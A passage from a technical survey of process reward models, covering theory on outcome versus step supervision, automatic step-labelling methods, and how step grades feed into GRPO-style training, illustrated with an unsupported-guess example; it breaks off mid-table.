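where $n$ is the number of solutions in the data and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. $C$ measures coverage. It compares how often $\pi$ takes each step in each situation with how often the policy that produced the data did so, and takes the largest ratio. If $C$ stays the same, doubling the number of steps means that the bound requires eight times as much data. That is a lot, but it is far better than a requirement that doubles with every extra step.

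The proof that totals can reveal something about steps relies on many solutions passing through the same intermediate state. What happens after that state does not depend on how a solution reached it. An estimate could be too high before the state and too low after it, but these errors cannot keep cancelling across solutions unless both are nearly constant. The theorem still guarantees only that the estimated totals are accurate. A single step's estimated reward can be wrong if an error in another step offsets it, which is a drawback for anyone trying to find the faulty step.

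The result depends on several assumptions:

- The recorded outcome is the sum of the true step rewards.
- The data covers the steps that the new policy will take.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- A fixed policy produced all the data before training began.

Coverage is a particular problem for language models. If the state is all the text so far, two solutions that differ by one early word never share a state again. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that, in this setting, $C$ essentially becomes a ratio of the probabilities of whole solutions. For example, if the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, the ratio for the whole solution is $2^{20}$, or about a million.

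The same paper also shows that developers who can restart the model from any point and check its answers can use a step's advantage as its reward without changing which policy is best at earning the outcome reward. A step's advantage is how much it raises the expected final reward above the policy's average from that point. Using the expected final reward without subtracting that average can lead to a worse policy. Rewarding advantage can still reward a guess, since the three-year guess in the Marlow solution would have an advantage of about +0.75 with the odds given earlier.

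### Labelling only some of the steps

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, is more pessimistic about relying on outcomes and considers labelling every $k$-th step as a compromise. Emadi assumes that a solution succeeds only if every step is valid, so the outcome is the product of the step labels, not their sum. A model that gets 99% of steps right will average 99 correct steps in a 100-step solution, but if errors are independent, only 37% of its solutions will be entirely correct.

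The main theorem concerns how hard it is to judge an early step from the outcome. A good step and a bad one lead to different situations, but later steps blur the difference, because a good start can go wrong and a bad start can recover. Suppose that at most a fraction $\eta$ of the difference survives each later step. To tell from outcomes whether step $t$ was good or bad, a learner then needs at least

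$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

solutions. Here $\Delta^2$ is the size of the difference immediately after step $t$, and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error rate, adding together the chances of mistaking good for bad and bad for good. The requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps between $t$ and the answer. With a million solutions, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.9$, a learner can judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. If $\eta$ is 0.7, it can look back only about 32 steps.

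A label partway through the reasoning restarts the signal's decay, because the learner only has to trace a fault as far as the next label. If the signal fades at a constant rate, evenly spaced labels work best. Otherwise, the labels should be closer together where it fades fastest.

The table uses Emadi's cost formula for a 40-step solution with $\eta = 0.8$. It assumes that labelling a step costs ten times as much as checking an answer and treats the lower bound on $n$ as the actual requirement. Both columns of results are relative, and one unit of cost is the price of checking one answer.

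| Labelled steps per solution | Longest gap | Solutions needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 7,523 | 7,523 |
| 1 | 20 | 87 | 954 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.3 | 289 |
| 7 | 5 | 3.1 | 217 |
| 39 | 1 | 1.25 | 489 |

In this example, labelling every fifth step costs less than half as much as labelling every step. But one human label can easily cost thousands of times as much as one automatic answer check. By the same formula, a single label halfway through a 40-step solution is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 86 answer checks. For a 100-step solution, the limit rises to about 70,000 checks, so human labels are more likely to be worthwhile for long solutions.

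These figures depend heavily on $\eta$, which nobody has established for real reasoning models. Emadi confirmed the decay on artificial chains built to have a known $\eta$. The language-model experiments tested other parts of the theory. In one, attempts at the same word problem tended to succeed or fail together, so 16 attempts were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. This suggests that sampling more attempts at each question is a poor substitute for step labels.

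The two papers are compatible. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that outcomes are nearly as informative as step labels if coverage is good, and Emadi argues that the coverage ratio grows exponentially in long chains of reasoning.

### When the answer hides the fault

Both analyses assume that a bad step affects the outcome. An unsupported claim that leaves the answer unchanged breaks this assumption, and more data does not fix the problem.

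Suppose a developer wants a right answer to earn 1 point and each unsupported step to lose 1 point. The Marlow solution should then score 0, but an automatic answer check records 1. Because the recorded outcome is not the sum of the true step rewards, the method of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie would estimate those rewards incorrectly. With the four attempts described earlier, the method would probably give the three-year guess a positive reward, because the guess appears only in the successful attempt.

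Emadi's product rule also fails, because the invalid step 2 makes the product of the labels 0 while the outcome is 1. If supported and unsupported versions of a step lead to right answers equally often, no number of solutions is enough to tell them apart by their outcomes. If the guess makes a right answer more likely, judging steps by outcomes would rate the unsupported version higher.

Labelling every $k$-th step also becomes less reliable. Someone who graded only every third line of the Marlow solution would see Holt's birth year, which is accurate, and miss the guess just above it. Asking the labeller whether everything so far is supported would catch the guess, but they would have to read every line to answer, which would save little work.

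Another option is to replace the answer check with a single judgement of whether the whole solution is sound. The outcome label would then reflect unsupported steps, which would remove the most serious objection to learning from outcomes. Lightman and colleagues tested something similar in their simulation, where whole-solution labels from the large PRM trained better graders than answer checks did. But human labellers have to read about as much to judge a whole solution as to find its first mistake, so they might as well record where the mistake is.

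A developer who wants to penalise unsupported claims in solutions with right answers has to pay for people, or some other grader, to read those solutions. DeepMind and OpenAI spent most of their labelling budgets on problems the model usually failed and on solutions with wrong answers. Their graders may still have learned to recognise unsupported steps wherever they occur, but relatively few of the labels came from solutions with right answers, where such steps are hardest to detect.

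## Labelling steps without human annotators

Since 2023, researchers have developed several ways to label steps with software, usually for far less than human annotators cost. Some infer a step's label from final answers, so they often miss unsupported claims that don't change the answer. Others use a model or tool to examine the step itself, which can catch such claims only if it has the right material to check them against.

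### Continuing the solution from each step

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) set the pattern for a method called continuation sampling. It starts with a problem, its reference answer and a solution that a model has written. To label step $t$, a program cuts the solution off after that step and has a language model finish it $K$ times. If $a^*$ is the reference answer and $a_j$ is the answer that continuation $j$ reaches, the soft label is the share of continuations that end correctly:

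$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{a_j = a^*\}$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. *Math-Shepherd* used eight continuations per step. On 160 steps that people had also labelled, labels from four continuations agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. With so few steps, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 80% and 91%.

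These are value-based labels, which measure how likely a step is to lead to the reference answer, not whether the step is supported. The table shows roughly what the labels would be for four possible steps in the Marlow Bridge case, where the reference answer is 38.

| Step | Continuations that reach 38 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
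| "It takes three years to build, so work began in 1928." | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| "It takes two years to build, so work began in 1929." | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| "The passage gives no starting date." | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Neither guess has any support, but they get opposite labels because one happens to match the reference. The accurate remark about the missing date gets the worst possible label, because a model that has just written it will usually decline to give an age. A grader trained on these labels would learn to score a lucky guess above an admission that information is missing.

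Hard labels are also unreliable when a problem is difficult for the model. If a continuation from some step succeeds with probability $q$, the step gets a positive label with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. When $K$ is 8, a wrong step from which 10% of continuations succeed gets a positive label 57% of the time, and a sound step in a problem so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed gets a negative label 66% of the time.

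The only cost is computing. Sampling eight continuations per step for 75,000 ten-step solutions produces six million continuations. At an assumed 300 tokens per continuation and $0.50 per million tokens, that costs about $900, compared with the estimate of $170,000 for human labels on the same number of solutions. For long chains of thought, with 100 steps per solution and 5,000 tokens per continuation, the cost rises to $150,000.

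OmegaPRM, a variant from 2024, uses a binary search for the first bad step, which reduces the number of continuations without changing what the labels measure. It tests the middle of a solution, then the middle of whichever half contains the first bad step, and so on. A 100-step solution needs about seven tests instead of 100.

### Comparing sampled, judged and human labels

A language model can also act as a judge, reading a solution and labelling each step directly. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team, compared this method with continuation sampling and human labels. The researchers labelled the same 860,000 solutions with both automatic methods, using the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They then trained a smaller model on each set of labels, and another on the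 human-labelled dataset PRM800K.

They tested the resulting graders by best-of-8 selection and on ProcessBench, a benchmark where a grader must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracies on faulty and correct solutions. The last two columns of the table give those accuracies for OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. All scores are percentages.

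| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 | Olympiad errors located | Correct Olympiad solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation sampling | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 12.7 | 41.3 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 24.7 | 97.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 35.7 | 87.3 |

Human labels produced the grader that was best at finding errors, by a wide margin and with less than a third of the data. Best-of-8 accuracy ranked the three graders in the opposite order, so a developer who relied on it alone would have picked the one that was worst at finding errors. The differences in best-of-8 accuracy were small, however, and a majority vote over the eight answers did better than any of the graders, at 66.2%.

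The grader trained on sampled labels also wrongly found errors in more than half of the correct Olympiad solutions. This fits the calculation above, since all eight continuations from a sound step in a hard problem often fail. Using such a grader in training would penalise a lot of good reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods. They kept a solution only if the judge and the sampled labels agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. A grader trained on this smaller set did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter grader, also trained on filtered labels, scored 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the much larger judge that had helped to filter those labels.

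This filter cannot keep solutions like the Marlow one with the correct label. Sampling finds no error in the solution, because the right answer remains reachable after every step. If the judge flags the three-year guess, the two methods disagree and the filter discards the solution. If the judge misses the guess, neither method finds an error, and the solution enters the training set as an example of sound reasoning.

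Even so, a grader trained on filtered labels can learn to find some wrong steps behind right answers. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions of this kind. Zhang and colleagues measured how often different graders located the wrong step, averaging over four sets of problems:

| Grader (7 billion parameters) | Wrong steps located behind right answers |
|---|---|
| Trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels | 3.8% |
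| Trained on PRM800K | 38.2% |
| Trained on filtered labels | 53.9% |

The grader presumably learned what a wrong step looks like from solutions with wrong answers, then recognised similar steps elsewhere. That is encouraging, but ProcessBench contains only mathematics problems, where a bad step is usually a false statement or a faulty inference. The three-year guess might well be true, so a grader that has learned to spot false statements may not flag it.

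A step grader trained on sampled labels can end up grading the answer instead. In four of the public PRMs that the Qwen researchers examined, the final step scored lowest in more than 40% of solutions. That step normally contains the answer, so the answer often decided a solution's score.

### Planting errors in correct solutions

A developer who inserts errors into a solution already knows where they are. In *FG-PRM*, Li, Luo and Du (2024) started with correct worked solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model insert six types of error into them.

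The method first checks whether a step could contain the chosen type of error. For example, a step can contradict the question only if it refers to something in the question. Llama 3 70B then receives the problem, the correct steps so far, instructions and two worked examples, and writes a faulty next step. The researchers expanded 700 solutions from each of two problem sets into 12,000 training examples per set, and trained six small graders, one for each type of error.

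The table compares these graders with GPT-3.5 simply prompted to look for errors. Each cell gives precision (the percentage of flagged steps that had the error), then recall (the percentage of errors found).

| Error type | What the planted step does | FG-PRM | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | Changes a detail from the question | 43 / 57 | 40 / 44 |
| Logical inconsistency | Misquotes or misuses an earlier step | 51 / 60 | 49 / 60 |
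| Instruction inconsistency | Does something the question did not ask for | 53 / 56 | 45 / 46 |
| Calculation error | Gets a sum or formula wrong | 41 / 55 | 42 / 54 |
| Factual inconsistency | Contradicts an established fact | 40 / 46 | 41 / 48 |
| Fabrication | Adds a claim that nobody can verify | 59 / 64 | 89 / 92 |

Fabrication is the closest match to the Marlow guess, and the specialised grader did worst on this type compared with GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small graders' limited knowledge of the world. Such knowledge may matter less for a step like the Marlow guess, because a reader can tell from the passage alone that it gives no construction time.

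The planted fabrications were also unusually easy to spot. One interrupts a routine vector calculation with the claim that a Dr. Sophia Patel has discovered the "Chrono Vector", so the standard formula needs changing. A high score on such examples is weak evidence that a grader would notice a plausible unsupported claim, such as "a bridge this size takes three years to build".

Planting errors does not always work. Li and colleagues checked 50 examples of each type by hand and found success rates from 88% to 100%. In one failure, the model was supposed to write a logically inconsistent step but instead evaluated the expression correctly. Without a manual check, a correct step like this would enter the training data labelled as an error.

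The method is cheap if correct worked solutions already exist. The researchers estimated that 12,000 examples would cost more than $400, or over three cents each, with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they used Llama to save money. Correct worked solutions are harder to find outside mathematics.

Using a separate grader for each type of error seemed to help in choosing solutions. When picking the best of 64 solutions to each problem from the MATH dataset, the six specialised graders together reached 58% accuracy, while a single grader trained on the same examples with only right-or-wrong labels reached 54%. Leaving out the fabrication grader lowered accuracy by two points, and leaving out the calculation grader lowered it by five.

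A developer could plant more realistic unsupported steps by editing the source instead of having a model invent errors in the solution. Suppose the Marlow passage had originally included the sentence "Construction took three years," and a fully supported solution used this fact in its second step. Deleting the sentence from the passage would make that step unsupported, though still true. The label would be correct as long as nothing else in the passage implied the missing fact.

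### Language models as judges

A judge can read a ten-step solution in one call, while continuation sampling needs 80 continuations. It also works without a reference answer, and the developer can change the definition of a fault by changing the prompt. That definition matters a great deal for unsupported claims. A judge asked whether each step is "correct" may accept the three-year guess as plausible. If it is asked which sentence of the passage establishes the step, it has to look for one that the passage does not contain.

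The quality of the labels depends heavily on the judge. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o had F1 scores of 61.2 and 61.9, while o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, reached 87.9. All three models date from 2024 and today's are far more capable, so the gap between the judge's labels and human labels in the Qwen comparison is probably out of date, at least for mathematics.

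A judge model that is better at mathematics still needs a standard for how much a step may assume without justification. Human annotators disagree about this standard, and if the prompt doesn't specify one, the model will apply an implicit one. A developer can cheaply measure how often the model's labels differ from people's by having people label a few hundred of the same steps.

### Graders that need no step labels

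Two methods from 2026 train a grader without labelling any steps in advance. The unsupervised PRM of Gadetsky and colleagues does not need reference answers either. It relies on the probabilities that a language model assigns to a "+" or a "−" after each step. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are these probabilities after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

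To score the possibility that there is no error, the method adds up $\log p_t^+$ over all the steps.

Suppose the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.98, 0.80, 0.99 and 0.97 to the four Marlow steps. Converting the scores back to probabilities gives 0.75 for "no error" and 0.20 for a first error at step 2, so the guess at step 2 passes. If the model had given step 2 only 0.30, the probability of a first error there would have been 0.69. The guess is therefore caught only if the model already gives it a low "+" probability.

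Gadetsky and colleagues improved on these raw scores by judging several solutions together, so that the marks on earlier solutions act as examples for later ones. They then trained a grader to choose error positions with high joint scores. The joint score could be very high when the method assigned the same error position to every solution in the batch, regardless of where the errors were, so they had to add a correction.

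Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 graphics processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a grader trained on human labels for the same solutions. The average F1 on ProcessBench was about 48, against 37 when the same base model judged each solution separately. The best graders trained with labels score much higher. But nothing in the method favours steps that lead to a reference answer, so it is a more natural candidate than continuation sampling for finding unsupported claims. It does not require a known answer, although the published tests all used mathematics.

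Jia and colleagues do use final answers, but they avoid sampling continuations. Their grader estimates the probability $p_t$ that the solution contains an error by step $t$. It combines the estimates into one prediction for the whole solution, giving more weight to higher probabilities:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Training pushes $\hat p$ towards 1 if the final answer is wrong and towards 0 if it is right. The number $\alpha$ controls how strongly the highest estimates dominate. With only the highest estimate, the grader stopped making useful predictions for steps before the last one and became an ORM. With the weighted version, a 7-billion-parameter grader reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for the same base model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s sampled labels.

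The Marlow solution shows the limits of this method. Suppose the grader correctly rates the guess as a likely error, and its estimated error probabilities are 0.05, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80. With $\alpha = 1$, $\hat p$ is about 0.70. Because the answer is right, training treats this high value as a mistake and lowers the estimates, including the one for the guess. The attempt that assumed two years has a wrong answer, so training raises its estimates, even though the guess and the assumption are equally unsupported. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that right answers reached through flawed reasoning violate the method's main assumption.

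Better labels for whole solutions could fix this. In another experiment, the researchers combined PRM800K's human step labels into one label per solution and used that instead of checking the answer. With $\alpha$ set to 0.2, a grader trained on these labels performed nearly as well as one trained on every step label. So the method can find faulty steps without step labels if the label for the whole solution reflects its reasoning. A strong language-model judge might supply such labels, since deciding whether a solution contains any unsupported claim is easier than locating each one.

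### Checking a step against a source

HHEM-2.1, a small entailment checker from the company Vectara, returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well a source supports a statement. The training methods FSPO and FaithRL use it to grade steps. Given the Marlow passage, a checker like this should give the opening date and Holt's birth year high scores and the three-year guess a low one. The checker does not use the reference answer, so it does not favour a guess that leads to 38.

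Each check is very cheap, because the model is small and reads only the source and one step. The difficulty is in giving it the right texts. Entailment checkers fail in several common ways:

- **The source is incomplete.** A true step gets a low score if it relies on background knowledge that the source does not contain, as some did in the sample that Jacovi and colleagues checked by hand.
- **The step makes no sense alone.** "She was 38 that year" does not identify the woman or the year. The checker may reject a sound step, or accept a false one because the pronoun could refer to someone else in the source.
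- **The claim needs several premises.** "Holt turned 41 in the year the bridge opened" follows from two sentences in the passage and a subtraction. A checker that compares the claim with one sentence at a time will not find support for it.
- **The wording is close but the meaning differs.** A passage that gives the year a bridge opened does not establish when work on it began. A careless checker may miss the difference because most of the words match.

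Some of these problems have partial remedies. A language model can rewrite each step to stand alone, for example by replacing "she" with "Ines Holt". The checker can receive the whole passage together with the earlier supported steps, as in ARES. A developer can also exempt common knowledge, but someone must first define what that includes.

*Math-Shepherd* found that labelling steps by whether a reference solution entailed them was less accurate than labelling them from sampled continuations. This is probably because a valid solution can take a different route, so its steps do not appear in the reference solution. Entailment is better suited to questions about a given passage, where every factual claim should come from the text.

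### Checking calculations with a tool

A developer can check mathematical steps with software that computes the answer. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *GroundedPRM* that language-model judges often reward fluent but incorrect reasoning. Their method turns each step into a query for Wolfram Alpha, a computational tool. In one example, a model solving the equations $x + y = 20$ and $60x - 30y = 660$ writes that $x = 14$. The tool returns $x = 14$ and $y = 6$, so the step passes.

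The training label does not come from this check alone. The method explores a tree of possible solutions, with up to three next steps at each point. A step $i$ gets $v_i = 1$ if the tool confirms it and $-1$ if it does not, and a finished solution gets $F = 1$ or $-1$ for its answer. The method combines the later steps and the answer into

$$u_i = \frac{1}{T-1-i} \sum_{j=i+1}^{T-1} d_j v_j + \beta F$$

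where $T$ is the number of steps, $d_j$ weights each later step and $\beta$ sets the importance of the answer. The step's label is positive if $u_i + v_i$ is above zero. If all the weights and $\beta$ equal 1, a step that fails the tool check still gets a positive label when every later step passes and the answer is right, because the total is $2 - 1 = 1$. The formula therefore lets in some of the outcome bias that the tool check was meant to remove.

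GroundedPRM was trained on about 40,000 labelled examples, a tenth of the data used to train the best automatically labelled PRM. It achieved a relative improvement of up to 26% in average performance on ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark.

A tool like this would not detect the Marlow guess. It can confirm that 1931 minus 3 is 1928, but it cannot establish that construction took three years. If the developer submits only the subtraction, the step passes. If the tool cannot handle the full claim, the method discards the solution, because it filters out reasoning that the tool cannot verify. In either case, the training data would contain few examples of unsupported factual claims.

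### Checking a step against the model's own knowledge

When there is no source or tool to check a step against, a grader can compare the step with the same model's answer to a direct question about the fact. This is one form of step-level self-consistency. For example, after reading a passage that gives the publication year of George Orwell's novel *1984*, a model may write in its reasoning that he wrote it in 1949, yet correctly answer "1948" when asked separately without the passage.

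The same approach can reveal when a model is guessing. A model asked eight times how long the Marlow Bridge took to build might variously answer three years, two years or five years, or say that it doesn't know. This variation suggests that the "three years" in its solution was a guess. The check requires several short questions per factual step, but no reference answer or human labels.

Consistent answers are less informative. If the model habitually gives three years for any bridge, all eight answers will agree and the guess will pass the check. Answer-only training tends to strengthen such habits, so the check could become less reliable as training goes on. A separate model with different habits would be a safer comparison, though it might lack facts that the first model has learned.

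### Judging support before correctness

A source can also be misleading or out of date. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, use the *1984* example to argue that a grader should assess support and truth separately. Their grader first checks whether a sentence matches the supporting documents, then writes out its reasoning, and then labels the sentence correct or incorrect.

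This method does need human annotators. The researchers took questions from Tencent's search engine and collected 8,648 answers containing 93,322 sentences. Annotators labelled each sentence as supported or unsupported by the documents. A different annotator then judged whether the sentence was true, using web searches and reference works, and wrote a short explanation. About 13% of the sentences were incorrect.

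The extra stages helped a little. A grader trained only on correctness labels had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.319 on incorrect sentences. Adding the support judgement raised it to 0.324, adding the written reasoning raised it to 0.338, and further reinforcement learning raised it to 0.345. Even the best version was poor at finding false sentences, which shows how much harder this is with everyday questions than with mathematics.

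The intermediate judgement is more useful than the final one for penalising unsupported claims. The annotation scheme includes a category for sentences that are correct but not supported by the documents. If the Marlow Bridge did take three years to build, the guess would belong in this category, and its final grade would be "correct". A developer who rewarded only that grade would reinforce the guess. Keeping both judgements lets the developer penalise the guess lightly and reserve the heavier penalty for claims that are unsupported and false.

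### Costs and blind spots compared

The table compares the methods on a ten-step solution, using the Marlow guess as an example of an unsupported claim that looks harmless. The last column is a judgement based on how each method works, since none of the studies tested this case.

| Method | What it needs | Cost of labelling or grading | Would it catch the three-year guess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation sampling | Reference answer | 80 continuations | No, it would approve the guess |
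| Sampling and judge, filtered for agreement | Reference answer | 80 continuations and one judge call | No, it would discard or mislabel the solution |
| Planted errors | Correct worked solutions | A few cents per training example, then a small grader | Only if the planted errors were realistic |
| Language-model judge | The passage and a clear definition of support | One call | Probably, if the prompt asked for evidence |
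| Unsupervised PRM | A capable base model | A few hours of training, then one pass | Only if the base model doubted the guess |
| Answer-supervised PRM | Right-or-wrong answer labels | Training, then one pass | Unlikely, because the answer is right |
| Entailment checker | A complete source and self-contained steps | Ten very small checks | Yes, in most cases |
| Mathematics tool | Steps that the tool can compute | Up to ten queries, plus the tree search | No, it would confirm only the subtraction |
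| Step-level self-consistency | Nothing beyond the model | Several short questions per factual step | Often, unless the model always guesses three |
| Support-then-correctness grader | Documents and human sentence labels | Human labelling and training, then one call | Yes at the support stage, but perhaps not in the final grade |

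## Turning a step's grade into a training penalty

A grade on a step affects the policy only after a training rule turns it into $\Psi_t$, the number that makes each token more or less likely. The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of grader. For example, FSPO and FaithRL check sentences with the same small entailment model, but FSPO would reinforce the three-year guess in the Marlow Bridge solution and FaithRL would penalise it.

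### Combining the step scores

The simplest rule combines the step scores into one number to choose which solutions to keep. Lightman and colleagues tried multiplying the scores and taking the lowest one, and they tested each method with neutral steps counted as positive and as negative. The best of the four combinations solved 78.2% of the test problems and the worst 77.4%, a difference of four problems out of 500.

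The two rules can disagree about long solutions. If a solution has 50 steps and each scores 0.98, the product is 0.36 and the minimum is 0.98. A four-step solution with three steps at 0.99 and one doubtful step at 0.40 has a product of 0.39, so multiplying would rank it above the longer solution, which has no doubtful steps. Lightman's team noticed a slight bias against longer solutions, and it would be much larger for a model that writes hundreds of steps. The minimum avoids this bias but depends only on the worst step, so a solution with one unsupported assumption scores the same as one with five equally bad ones.

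If the developer then fine-tunes the policy on the selected solutions, neither rule shows the policy which line was at fault.

### Training on the best-graded next step

A developer can keep the information about individual steps by choosing one step at a time. The policy writes several candidates for the next step, the grader scores them, a program adds the highest-scoring one to the solution, and the process repeats. Fine-tuning on the chosen steps then makes them more likely. After "The bridge opened in 1931", the candidates might include the three-year guess, a two-year guess and "The passage gives no starting date." All three follow the same text, so any difference in their grades comes from the candidates. A grader that checks for support would give the last one the highest score.

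This takes a lot of sampling, and it lowers the probability of the guess only indirectly, because the probabilities of all continuations have to add up to 1. Training on pairs, with the best candidate preferred to the worst, lowers its probability directly, and researchers have used step-level pairs like this to train systems that retrieve documents. Both versions can favour a step that does nothing to answer the question, because a line copied from the passage is always well supported.

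### One advantage for every token

Most recent methods start from GRPO. In symbols, as in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026), the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the rollout's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group of $G$ rollouts. In practice, a tiny constant added to $\sigma$ prevents division by zero. For each token, training then tries to increase

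$$\text{the smaller of } \rho A_i \text{ and } \rho' A_i$$

averaged over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group. The ratio $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. The clipped ratio $\rho'$ is the same number, but it cannot go more than $\epsilon$ above or below 1. Clipping stops a single update from going too far. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, a token with a positive advantage gains nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage loses nothing more once its probability has fallen by 20%.

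Every token in the rollout shares the same $A_i$. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem for rewards that depend only on the output. In GRPO, $A_i$ therefore shows which rollouts did well, but not which tokens were responsible.

Adding step grades to $R_i$ doesn't solve this problem, because an unsupported step still gets the same advantage as the rest of the rollout. Each grade also has less influence in a longer rollout. Changing one sentence's grade from +1 to −1 lowers the average grade by 0.5 in a four-sentence rollout but by only 0.02 in a 100-sentence one.

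*DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, keeps GRPO's reward and its comparison within the group but replaces $A_i$ with a separate advantage for each step. FSPO and FaithRL do something similar for sentences of reasoning. They differ mainly in how they treat a sentence that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

### FSPO flips the sign for contradictions

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, proposed factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation, or FSPO. It splits the reasoning into $N$ sentences and compares each with the evidence for the question. Sentence $j$ gets a grade $f_j$ of 1 if the evidence entails it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. The rollout's reward is

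$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After computing the advantage $A$ in the usual way, FSPO adjusts it for each sentence:

| Rollout's advantage | Supported sentence | Neutral sentence | Contradicted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | $A$ | $A$ | $-A$, now negative |
| Negative | $-A$, now positive | $A$ | $A$ |

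Suppose the checker grades the four steps in the Marlow case 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and the answer matches the reference, so the reward is 1.5. The other three attempts receive only their mean grades as their reward. The table uses plausible grades for them and compares the resulting advantages with those from rewarding answers alone.

| Attempt | Sentence grades | FSPO reward | FSPO advantage | Answer-only advantage |
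|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes three years of building | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1.5 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| Writes that the passage gives no starting date | 1, 1 | 1.0 | +0.47 | −0.58 |
| Assumes two years of building | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −0.94 | −0.58 |
| Treats 1931 as the year work began | −1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −0.94 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.53. Some software divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation, which would lower +1.41 to +1.22. FSPO improves on answer-only training here because the attempt that reports the missing date now has a positive advantage.

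It does not penalise the three-year guess in step 2, however. That step is neutral, so it keeps the full +1.41, the same as the opening date that the model copied correctly. Only a contradiction flips the sign. If the model had written "Holt was born in 1895" in a rollout with a positive advantage, that sentence would have received a negative advantage.

The sign rule also prevents accurate sentences in failed attempts from being penalised. In the last row, the claim that work began in 1931 keeps its −0.94, while the two supported sentences change to +0.94. Under plain GRPO, all four sentences would have received the same penalty.

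Li and Ng did not penalise neutral sentences because reasoning models write many phrases, such as "Wait" or "Aha", that no passage could support. But treating all neutral sentences alike puts this harmless filler in the same category as unsupported assumptions. A grader could separate them by first checking whether the sentence makes a factual claim.

The boundary between neutral and contradicted also depends on how one divides the range of scores from HHEM-2.1, FSPO's entailment checker, into three bands. With a high enough lower cut-off, the Marlow guess would count as contradicted and FSPO would penalise it.

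### Whether answer-only training adds unsupported claims

Li and Ng developed FSPO because they believed that training on answers alone makes models hallucinate more. They compared six standard language models with six related reasoning models on three hallucination benchmarks, and the reasoning models did much worse. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 gave truthful answers 53.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 45.2% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.7%, while a model of the same size trained to imitate R1's reasoning scored 6.9%.

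These comparisons are weak evidence about the reward. The models in each pair differ in many other ways, and four of the six reasoning models learned by imitating R1's solutions, not by reinforcement learning. Some of the scores also look too low to be caused by hallucination alone. In HaluEval-QA, a model has to pick the correct answer from two candidates, so random guessing should score about 50%. The 7-billion-parameter imitator scored 11.6%, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer in a form the evaluation could read.

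Li and Ng also offer a theoretical explanation. When the policy has only a small probability $p$ of finding the right answer, most rollouts give no learning signal. In their simplified model, the variance of the update divided by the square of its mean is $(1-p)/p$. This ratio is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 but 99 when $p$ is 0.01, so learning from hard problems is very noisy. They argue that the policy must also keep its outputs varied to have a chance of finding right answers, which leaves more room for false statements. A policy that always gives the same wrong answer receives no signal to change.

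Step grades help with the last of these problems. If every rollout in a group has the wrong answer, GRPO's advantages are all zero, but FSPO can still distinguish the rollouts by how well the evidence supports them. The theory explains why answer-only training can be slow or get stuck, but it does not establish that a model will make more unsupported claims after training than before.

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) tested this more directly. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 to reason about given passages, once with a reward based only on the answer and once with a reward that added a PRM's judgements of step support. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, then judged what percentage of steps the passages supported. The table gives both judges' figures, with Qwen's first.

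| Policy | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.7 / 68.2 | 63.6 / 64.8 | 74.6 / 74.1 |
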